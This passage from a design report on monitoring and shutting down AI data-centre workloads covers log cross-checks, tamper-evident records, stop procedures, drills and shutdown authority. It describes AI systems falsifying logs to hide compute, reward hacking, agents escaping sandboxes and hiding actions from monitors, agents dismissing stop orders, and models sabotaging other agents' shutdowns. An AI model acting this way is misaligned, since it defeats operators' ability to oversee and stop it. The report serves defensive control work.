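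Comparing the log with independent power measurements can reveal false entries. For example, an accelerator and its share of the server might use 1.8 kilowatts when working and 0.4 when idle. If the log lists 1,000 accelerators as idle while they are training a model, the hall draws 1.4 megawatts more than the log implies. In a hall drawing about 10 megawatts, a meter accurate to 1 per cent has an error of only 0.1 megawatts, so the difference is much too large to be meter error.

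A single copy of the example model is harder to find. Its eight accelerators add 11 kilowatts, which is less than the hall meter's error and only just exceeds a busway meter's error of 8 kilowatts. A rack meter has an error of about 1.3 kilowatts and would easily detect the added load. The site therefore needs an independent meter on every rack to catch one hidden copy.

Coolant temperature provides another check. The 1,000 supposedly idle accelerators would warm the hall's coolant, which flows at 215 litres per second, by an extra 1.6°C. To stay hidden, the AI system would have to falsify the power and temperature readings so that they matched, which is much harder if the two kinds of sensor come from different makers and send their readings over different cables.

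When two records contradict each other, either could be false, and a faulty sensor is a more common cause than deception. Someone should check the rack with a hand-held meter before drawing conclusions. If accelerators that should be idle are drawing full power, staff can stop them before finding out who changed the log.

### Protecting stored records

Chained fingerprints make later changes detectable. The logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

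*new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)*

Each log entry has a fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so if someone alters or deletes an old entry, all later fingerprints stop matching. An intruder who controls the logging computer could recalculate the whole chain, so the site sends its latest fingerprint to an outside party every minute. The intruder can then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without leaving evidence. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints take up 46 kilobytes a day.

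The site keeps its records in write-once storage because the fingerprints can't restore a deleted entry. No one, including an administrator, can change or erase a record there until its retention period ends. The outside party also holds a copy in case a fire destroys the originals or the operator won't hand them over.

Copying all the accelerator measurements off the site would take 320 megabits per second, about a third of the outbound cap. The one-minute averages need only about 5 megabits per second, so the example site sends those, along with the scheduler and credential logs, and keeps the full measurements in the building. If responders cut the outside connections, a device owned by the outside party and kept in a locked cabinet on the site continues to collect the fingerprints.

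These methods protect an entry only after the site has stored it. If a sensor reports a false value, the chain preserves it, so the site also needs separate sensors.

### Keeping tenants' secrets

Detailed records can reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical measurements to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, or even users' text. Coarse counters carry less risk, because they don't record the model or its data. The example site therefore deletes fast current traces within a day unless they relate to an alert, and keeps only summary numbers. Each tenant can see its own records, the operator sees how much equipment each tenant uses, and the outside party gets a copy with codes in place of tenants' names.

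An operator can also reveal one log entry without exposing the rest by arranging the entries' fingerprints in a tree. The operator combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, and gives it to the inspector in advance. To show later that one entry out of a million was in the log, the operator discloses that entry and 20 fingerprints from the tree, which total 640 bytes. Each entry must include a random number, or the inspector could test guesses about the hidden entries.

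Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activity and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. An inspector may then not need to know what every job was. The example site has 108 million accelerator-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 31 million accelerator-hours, so the operator has to account for at least 71 per cent of the total. The inspector should assume a high utilisation, because a hidden run that reached 60 per cent would need only 21 million, and the operator would have to account for 81 per cent. Someone could still split a run between sites, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

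The register has to be accurate, and inspectors can check it by rerunning a random selection of the declared jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten find this measure in three of the eight proposed agreements they compare. To keep the jobs secret, inspectors have to rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. The code could read the private logs and report only whether a run exceeded the threshold. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, are also immature for this purpose. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can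 pass a zero-knowledge proof of inference with little computation.

The fingerprint tree and an independent auditor bound by confidentiality are probably enough to settle a dispute between an operator and a tenant. The more elaborate methods are mainly useful between governments, which would not accept each other's auditors.

### What to install during construction

Flow meters and temperature probes should be installed in the coolant pipes before the pipes are filled, and the UPS output meters should be working before commissioning so that they record a baseline. Rack meters and recorders for the network taps can be added later in the space reserved for them. The builder should also provide a separate room for the log store and a cable route to a roof antenna that supplies accurate time.

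Adding sensors inside servers depends on the manufacturer. Shin and colleagues found it difficult to get unplanned sensors added, and advise telling suppliers what is needed as early as the previous generation of machines. The example site should therefore specify its accelerator counters, and any current probes inside the server, before it orders the first chips.

Staff can add almost everything else later in software, including extra fields in the scheduler's log, flow records from the switches, chained fingerprints, workload classifiers and the compute estimate. A new classifier can also work on old measurements if the site stored them often enough. But no software can recover a log-in or file copy that nobody recorded, so the credential and model-file logs have to start before the first tenant arrives.

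## Stopping workloads through software

Staff need the records of models and credentials both to investigate a workload and to stop it. They also need software to end one copy of the example model without switching off its whole rack. The requirements allow five minutes for this, counted from the decision.

### The orderly stop

The times below are design targets, except for the two minutes for the checkpoint, which follow from the storage speed assumed earlier.

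| Minutes after the decision | Step | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Freeze new jobs | A freeze command that also blocks automatic restarts |
| 0:15–0:45 | Revoke credentials | A list of the credentials each copy holds or could read |
| 0:45–1:00 | Cut outside access | Network addresses that belong to one workload only |
| 1:00–3:00 | Save a checkpoint, if safe | A separate store that the workload can write to but not read or erase |
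| 3:00–4:00 | End the processes | The location of every copy, and remote control of its servers |
| 4:00–5:00 | Confirm that computation has ceased | A rack meter that doesn't rely on the servers' software |

The freeze comes first because cluster software usually replaces whatever fails. If a tenant has asked for 100 copies of a model and staff stop one, the software starts another. Staff therefore have to lower the requested number before they stop any copies.

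A stolen password remains useful after the program that stole it has ended, so staff revoke credentials early. Many services accept a temporary access token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. With one-hour tokens, a workload could keep its access for up to an hour after revocation. The example site therefore issues two-minute tokens. For 6,250 copies of the model, that means about 52 renewals a second, which is easy to handle. However, services would begin to fail within two minutes if the credential server broke down, so the site needs at least two credential servers.

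The inventory can list only the credentials the site issued. If the workload could have read any others, staff have to ask the issuing companies to revoke those too, because only the issuer can revoke a credential. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke credentials it had found, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

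Cutting outside access has to come before saving the checkpoint, because saving takes two minutes, long enough for a connected workload to send out 15 gigabytes at the site's outbound cap.

Staff skip the checkpoint if the system may be resisting. Saving also helps little when the training itself has gone wrong, because the newest checkpoint contains the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw signs that a model in training was earning rewards without completing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Three days of computing on the whole example site would cost $10.8 million. Keeping every daily checkpoint from the 28-day run takes 336 terabytes, or 12 drives costing €6,000, so the operator has no good reason to delete any during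 the run.

Staff first send the program a request to finish, which it can ignore. If it is still running after 30 seconds, they force a stop, and the operating system ends the program without needing a response from it. If a server doesn't respond at all, they switch it off over the management network.

The eight accelerators that run one copy draw about 11 kilowatts less when idle, and the rack's meter should show the drop. Changes in the neighbouring copies' load could hide the drop, so staff may have to pause those copies for a few seconds. They also check the racks listed as idle, in case the workload has restarted there.

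Someone could still restart the model from its stored files. Fortune reported that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype after the July incident and restricted researchers' access to it. At the example site, two people would each hold part of the decryption key.

The inventory should identify a model by the fingerprint of its weights, because one model may run under several product names. Adjusting or compressing the weights changes the fingerprint, so each entry also needs to record which model that version came from.

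### Graduated responses

Many incidents call for a more limited response than stopping a whole model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, distinguishes throttling and suspension from shutdown, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. How the designer divides access to the models determines what staff can stop separately.

| Scope | Response | Design choice that makes it possible |
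|---|---|---|
| One task | Block an action and pause or end the task | A monitor that checks each action before it runs |
| One user | Suspend or restrict the account | Every request carries a verified identity |
| One capability | Turn off a tool or refuse a type of request | Tools and their keys sit outside the model |
| One model | Stop all its copies and derivatives | An inventory by fingerprint and origin |
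| One cluster | Stop every workload in a hall | Separate power, network and scheduler controls for each hall |

Every request at the example site passes through a gateway, a server that checks who sent it and which models that person may use. Blocking an account at the gateway achieves little if the tenant can also contact the model's servers directly, so the network has to block direct connections.

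A similar arrangement works for capabilities such as running code or searching the web. The model sends a request to a broker, a program that holds the necessary keys and makes the call. Staff can turn off code execution for every workload by changing one setting in the broker, while the models continue to answer questions. Likewise, Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to keep access keys outside the test environment.

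At the smallest scale, Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced software that can pause or stop individual tasks. Anthropic's classifier for tests and evaluations looks for attempts to escape the testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that may pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews it. If a customer's own software is using the model, the task stops instead. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and initially planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers.

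Such precision takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its internal monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If the example site ran only monitored inference, about 8,300 of its accelerators would do the monitoring, at a cost of $600,000 a day. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

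### The cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an order aimed at some users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ended up cutting off every user of both. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic attributes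 the order only to the US government, but Fortune (2026) named the Commerce Department, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says a US official confirmed this.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the cutoff was so broad because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government's reason is less clear. Anthropic linked the order to Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the letter gave no specific details. It also disputed the danger, saying that several less capable models could find the same software flaws.

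The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff.

If Anthropic had already verified each account holder's nationality, it might have kept some individual customers connected. Business accounts are harder to screen because one account may carry requests from thousands of people. Greenberg Traurig points out that foreign employees can also reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents. The gateway would need verified information about the person behind every request. Collecting that information is intrusive, and the next order might depend on something other than nationality.

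An approved list is easier to build. When an order arrives, the gateway disconnects everyone except organisations that have already passed the relevant checks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned first to approved organisations and that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But for a product as widely used as Fable 5, such a list would have excluded most customers.

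### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Most of the two companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 were narrower than the export-control cutoff. Many affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. The autumn pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

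| Company and period | What it stopped | Duration or restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 20 July | Internal access to one long-running model | OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Staff reviewed each workload separately |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
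| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | Longer than two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models | 11 days |

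The companies usually chose which workloads to stop based on what they could do, such as run code or reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then began moving work to its more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. An operator can make similar choices only if the inventory lists each workload's tools and connections as well as its model.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and some details are unclear. OpenAI described its largest run as "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it may not have started when OpenAI put it on hold.

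The pauses are good evidence that developers can tolerate interruptions of days or weeks to training. Most were precautions that companies took after an incident, so they are poor evidence for a five-minute stop. Leaving the whole example site idle for two weeks would cost $50 million in lost computing, but an operator that pauses only risky training can use the machines for something else.

### Keeping AI agents out of the stopping path

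AI agents increasingly manage the infrastructure they run on. Anthropic says that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. At its maximum of 25 million tokens a second, the example site could support 500,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each. Devoting 1 per cent of that capacity to running the site itself would mean 5,000 agents.

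Staff might order AI agents that manage the scheduler and passwords to stop every copy of the model the agents run on. When the agents revoke that model's credentials, they lose their own access while its processes are still running. Running the agents on a different model avoids this problem, but that model could also misjudge the order. Anthropic's preliminary investigation of its own incidents found that models told they were in a simulation may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. An agent might similarly dismiss a genuine stop order as a test.

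Agents may also be able to disable the checks on their own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Relying on another company's model is also risky, because a response team whose tools ran only on Fable 5 would have lost them on 12 June.

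The argument for using agents is that they are fast. People can't inspect thousands of workloads in ten minutes, and OpenAI argues that having models do security work will let safeguards keep up with the models' abilities. This is a good reason to let agents look for problems and recommend which workloads to stop. An ordinary program can carry out the stop without an agent, because the steps hardly vary.

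At the example site, the stopping program runs on two small servers in the control room, which use the essential power supply. The program has its own accounts and a copy of the inventory. Agents may help maintain the original inventory, so staff regularly compare it with the power and network records. An agent can cut one workload's outside connections, but it can't alter the stopping program or lift a stop.

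### Services that depend on the stopped model

When Fable 5's revised safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. An operator can also redirect requests this way when a whole model stops, provided a replacement is ready. Loading a fallback of the same size into all 6,250 places at the example site would take more than 17 hours from shared storage supplying 100 gigabytes a second. If each group of servers kept a copy on its own drives and read it at 10 gigabytes a second, loading would take 100 seconds.

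The fallback must also not have the fault that caused the stop. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report, so switching models would not have removed that ability. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check alternative model names and automatic routing, which might send requests back to the suspended model.

Automatic fallback is dangerous if the problem is an agent's behaviour, because the agent could carry on with the replacement model. Its owner may also be unable to stop it. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent. The example site therefore lets ordinary questions pass to the replacement model but holds agents' tasks until a person has reviewed them.

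Customers may get no notice of a stop. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent registers new clients. If the model stops after the agent has created a billing record but before it has checked the client, someone has to find and finish the job. Customers should therefore log each completed step outside the agent. The gateway can send every affected customer a message that names the stopped model, any fallback and the time of the next update. The operator can delay a planned stop so that customers can finish their work, but should not delay an emergency stop.

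The operator should set the conditions for restarting before an incident, when nobody is pressing to get a particular workload back. OpenAI's repairs in the week before the Hugging Face breach were too narrow because they closed particular openings without stopping the agents from looking for others. OpenAI removed exposed credentials and says it also erased the agents' message board, but agents reached the public internet soon after the evaluations resumed.

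OpenAI's autumn restart was more demanding. The company had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed after OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

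At the example site, a workload restarts only after staff have preserved the evidence, replaced the workload's credentials and tested a fix for the behaviour that led to the stop. Someone outside the team that owns the workload has to approve the restart, which begins with a few copies. External conditions may also apply to a restart. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity in return for the end of the controls.

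### What can be added to a running cluster

Staff can add the freeze command, the stopping program, customer messages and restart rules to a cluster that is already running. They can also build the inventory by scanning the stored models and the scheduler's records, although the first version will probably miss some copies. Monitors need spare accelerators, but staff can add them without rebuilding the cluster.

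Adding a gateway or a broker is harder once tenants have written software that contacts models directly or stores its own keys, because every tenant then has to change its programs. Shorter-lived tokens cause similar trouble for software that can't renew them. Collecting verified identities from existing customers is slow, and some may refuse.

Such changes can take a long time. OpenAI had to move research workloads to stronger isolation, and a significant number were still paused on 18 August, a month after it discovered the incident. The company reported "great cost and delays". The example site avoids most of this by requiring the gateway, the broker and two-minute tokens in the first tenant's contract.

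## Testing the shutdown mechanism and protecting it from misuse

Engineers have to try shutting down a site to show that it can be done, because contract terms and written procedures don't prove it. Data-centre builders already run a sequence of tests, and shutdown trials can be added to it.

### Where the tests belong

ASHRAE's *Commissioning and Performance Validation* divides commissioning into five levels. The last column lists the trials that the example site adds.

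| Level | Usual purpose | Added trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory | Check equipment before shipment | Suppliers trip each breaker through both of its coils and produce attestation reports from a full rack |
| 2. Installation | Check delivery and placement | Staff match serial numbers to the inventory and trace every feed to every rack |
| 3. Pre-functional | Check that each part is ready to run | Staff test each trip circuit, compare rack meters with a hand-held one and synchronise the clocks |
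| 4. Functional | Test each system under varied conditions | Electric heaters draw 10 megawatts in a hall, and staff cut the computing board while the pumps and logs keep running |
| 5. Integrated | Test all systems together, including failures | With the site at 100 megawatts, staff stop one workload, then one hall, then everything |

Level 5 also tests the monitoring. An engineer starts an undeclared training run without telling the control room, and the alert has to arrive within 10 minutes. Another engineer deletes a job from the scheduler's log to see whether anyone notices that the log no longer matches the power readings. For the final trial, the site runs on its generators, so disconnecting it from the grid would not cut its power.

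According to ASHRAE, builders often finish the control systems last and put off operator training until there is no time for it. ASHRAE considers commissioning levels 4 and 5 the best chance for staff to practise without much risk. The people who will have authority to stop the site should therefore give the orders in these trials, using the procedures they will follow once the site is operating.

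The trials are cheapest at this stage because level 5 interrupts the computers anyway. Six extra hours at full load use 600 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $42,000 at the price given earlier, and wages add to that. Once customers are using the data centre, six idle hours cost $900,000 in lost computing, not counting contract penalties. Delaying the opening to run trials loses computing at the same rate, so the schedule needs to include the trials from the start.

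### What counts as a pass

The time to a confirmed stop runs from the shutdown order until independent meters show that the computers have stopped. The test has to stop 100 per cent of the machines, because a pass mark of 99.9 per cent would allow 50 accelerators to keep running, enough for six copies of the example model.

Restart time runs until the halls carry their normal load again, so it includes the gradual reconnection that the grid needs.

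The number of false activations per year is the hardest measure to test in advance. Engineers can arm the system for 30 days with its output disconnected and count how often it would have fired. If it never does, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 36 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one every ten years would take 30 years without a false activation, so the evidence has to come mainly from the design.

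Reliability is easier to demonstrate. If a shutdown works with probability *r*, then *n* trials in a row all succeed with probability *rⁿ*. To claim at least 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, the clean run has to be long enough that a mechanism with exactly 99 per cent reliability would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1*

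That requires 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim requires 473 trials in total. Claiming 90 per cent reliability requires only 29 trials without a failure, while claiming 99.9 per cent requires 2,995.

The 299 single-workload trials are affordable: at ten minutes each, they take about 50 hours on eight accelerators, or $1,200 of computing. For the halls, engineers can run 30 trials in each of the ten at level 4, using heaters that restart at once. Once the data centre is open, 300 hour-long hall trials would cost $4.5 million. Thirty clean trials in one hall support a claim of only about 90 per cent reliability for that hall, so a stronger claim depends on pooling the results, which assumes that the halls behave alike. The breakers' manufacturer also has to confirm that the breakers can withstand so many openings under load.

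Nobody will shut down the whole site 299 times to test the mechanism. A single successful full-site test supports a claim of only 5 per cent reliability, but running one can expose wiring faults that no smaller test would find. All the results in the following case are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workload, order to confirmed stop | Under 5 minutes in 299 of 299 trials | Slowest took 4 minutes 20 seconds | Pass |
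| One hall, computing load cut | 300 of 300 trials | 300 of 300 | Pass |
| Whole site, order to confirmed stop | 30 minutes | 47 minutes | Fail |
| Accelerators stopped within 30 minutes | 50,000 | 49,928 | Fail |
| False activations | None in 30 days | None | Pass, on weak evidence |
| Restart after an ordered stop | 6 hours | 5 hours | Pass |

One rack kept running because installers had left it on the temporary supply they used to test it. The hall trials missed this because they took place before the racks arrived. The site fails and can't open until electricians remove the supply, check every other rack for the same mistake and repeat the full test.

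The 299-trial calculation covers random faults, but an attacker will look for cases where the shutdown fails. Some trials should therefore include agents that try to prevent the stop. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, which tested whether 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The models interfered in 38.3 per cent of the multi-agent runs and 8.4 per cent of the control runs. Rates from these controlled experiments don't predict what will happen at a working site.

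Suppliers' claims also need testing. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. The company says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A buyer can include such an evasion attempt in its trials.

### Drills and decay

A shutdown system that passes on opening day can develop faults that nobody notices, because it normally does nothing. Suppose each hall develops a hidden fault that would block its shutdown once every 20 years on average. A fault goes undetected for half the time between drills on average, so the chance that a hall can't stop when needed is roughly:

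*0.05 faults per year × years between drills / 2*

With annual drills, the chance of failure is 2.5 per cent, which is too high to support the 99 per cent claim. Drills every four months reduce it to 0.8 per cent. Ten halls then need 30 drills a year. If each drill takes an hour, the lost computing costs $450,000 a year, or less if staff combine drills with planned maintenance.

Operators can run a whole-site drill without cutting the power. With the breakers in test mode, the control room sends a real order, and technicians check that it reaches every trip circuit. A breaker left in test mode stays disabled, so a second person should check each one after the drill.

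Decay shows in different ways:

- **Bypassed breakers:** current continues after the order, or the alarm stays silent when a technician deliberately breaks a trip circuit.
- **Expired keys:** the breaker controller rejects an order from a legitimate key holder.
- **Unlisted machines:** a rack draws power that the inventory can't explain.
- **Staff who don't know their authority:** the order comes late because someone first telephones a manager.

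Staff are probably the hardest part of a shutdown mechanism to keep reliable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past him without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they support telling people plainly that they may act.

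Staff may also dismiss a real alarm because it resembles a familiar fault. Perez recounts that at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a long-standing minor problem. A toxic chemical was causing the alarms, and its release killed four workers. Some drills at the example site should therefore begin with an alert that looks like a common sensor fault. Some should also take place at night without warning.

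Outside checks may also become common. A UK amendment proposed compulsory drills, and a September 2026 executive order by California's governor called for continuing independent verification of shutdown mechanisms.

### Who can give the order

The person who notices a danger often lacks the authority to stop the work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Similarly, anyone at the example site can ask for a stop, and two on-duty responders using separate accounts can order one for a single workload.

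Shutting down the whole site requires a wider group, because a mistake would do more harm. Five parties each hold a signing key: the shift supervisor, the operator's head of security, the firm that runs the machines, the developer and an outside monitor. The breaker controller acts when it has three valid signatures. Dividing a single key into five pieces would give similar protection but, unlike separate signatures, would require someone to assemble the complete key on a computer that an intruder might control.

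The rule for authorising a shutdown affects its reliability as much as the breakers do. Suppose each key holder responds within ten minutes nine times out of ten. A rule that needs both of two named people would then succeed 81 per cent of the time, while one that needs any three of five would succeed 99.1 per cent of the time. If a thief has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of stealing any one key, the chance of getting three is about one in 100,000. This protection largely disappears if all five holders use the same password service.

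Even 99.1 per cent, combined with equipment that works 99 per cent of the time, gives about 98 per cent overall. The site therefore also has a local control. Two people in the building turn separate keys, and the signal reaches the trip coils through its own wiring rather than the network. A remote intruder would find this control difficult to misuse, but it needs people on site. Remote activation works even when the building is empty or unsafe, though an attacker may be able to imitate it. Where the building has an emergency power-off button for the fire department, the two-key rule does little to stop a malicious insider, who can press that button alone.

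Every remote order needs a signature and a single-use number. Perez describes a stranger who got an AI agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges just by changing his display name to match the owner's. An impersonator can fool staff on the telephone too, so a spoken instruction should never be enough.

After a shutdown, someone also has to make sure the system stays off. In 2013, firefighters put out a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left the engine off. Nothing then supplied air to the brakes, and the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where 47 people died in the fire and explosions. A data centre technician could likewise follow a repair procedure correctly and restore power to a hall that was meant to stay off. Padlocks on the open breakers reduce that risk, and removing them should require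 the same three signatures as the shutdown.

### Stopping or running by default

When a control signal disappears, equipment can either keep running or stop. As early as 1898, Britain's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal to treat the silence as a danger signal and stop. Many chemical plants also move to a safe state when they lose power or a control signal, though Perez notes that the main technical standard does not require this.

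A design that stops by default needs repeated permission to continue. Petrie chose this approach for his security blocks because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location. He suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work.

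A data centre designed to run by default shuts down only if a shutdown command succeeds. Faults in this design are harder to notice, because a site with a failed trip circuit looks the same as a healthy one. In a design that stops by default, the same fault causes an outage, which someone will investigate within minutes. An attacker who jams the control link can prevent a shutdown in the first design and cause an outage in the second.

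The example site can respond to a loss of contact with the control room according to what each hall is used for. A hall used for training or for testing unreleased models loses its outside connections after one minute without contact and begins an ordered stop after 15 minutes. A hall serving customers keeps running while a member of staff goes there with a radio and the local keys. The pumps keep their power in both cases.

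### The shutdown system as a target

CALEA, the American wiretapping law described earlier, required telephone companies to build interception systems, and hackers later gained access to some of those systems. The United States attributes the hacking campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, to a Chinese state-backed group. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group accessed at least nine American telecoms firms and their systems for handling law-enforcement requests.

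In November 2024, a joint statement from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was more cautious. It said the intruders had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests, but didn't say which systems it came from. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that a senior FBI official went further in December, confirming that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment but saying it wasn't necessarily where they first got in. At two companies, they had explored other parts of the network before moving to it.

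Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that attackers will seek out an access system that the law requires, but weak evidence that such a system lets them into the rest of the network. The group's aim was to copy information, and none of these accounts describes it using the interception systems to cut off service. At a data centre, however, the greater danger is that someone triggers a shutdown or disables the shutdown mechanism.

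Malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, later named Triton, is a closer precedent. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The example site's breaker controllers should accept new programming only when someone turns a physical switch on the cabinet, and staff should compare the controllers' software with a stored copy at every drill.

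Copied information can help with a later attack. An FBI official said the group was probably keeping its stolen data "in perpetuity", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). After a similar theft at the example site, staff could replace the signing keys in a day, but the stolen drawings would still show where the breakers are. Key holders outside the site are also targets. According to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*, the FBI has confirmed suspicious activity on its own networks, which reportedly affected systems for managing wiretap warrants.

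A law that requires companies to build in access may not require them to protect it. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks, but it revoked the ruling later that year by two votes to one (Jacobs, *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*). *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (Federal News Network, 2025) reports that the commission's chairman argued the ruling exceeded the agency's authority. The agency now relies more on voluntary measures. The operator of the example site should therefore include security tests in its own acceptance criteria, with a hired team trying to trigger a false shutdown and to block a real one.

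The results need to reach someone who can insist on repairs. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that for four years CISA withheld a 2022 study of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the attacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers didn't get in through a signalling weakness the study had identified. The outside monitor should receive a full report on the example site's weaknesses, although publishing that report would help attackers.

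### Weighing a false shutdown against a failed one

Stronger protection against one kind of error usually increases the other. A simple comparison adds the expected cost of both:

*annual cost = false shutdowns per year × cost of each + emergencies per year × chance that the shutdown fails × harm from a failure*

Suppose a false shutdown of the whole site costs $3 million, made up of $900,000 for six idle hours and an assumed $2.1 million for damaged hardware and contract penalties. Suppose also that an emergency that requires shutting down the site occurs once in 50 years. The failure rates below are assumptions, and *H* is the harm a successful shutdown would have prevented.

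| | Runs by default | Stops by default |
|---|---|---|
| False shutdowns per year | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance that a needed shutdown fails | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Annual cost of false shutdowns | $150,000 | $3 million |
| Annual cost of failed shutdowns | 0.001 × *H* | 0.0002 × *H* |

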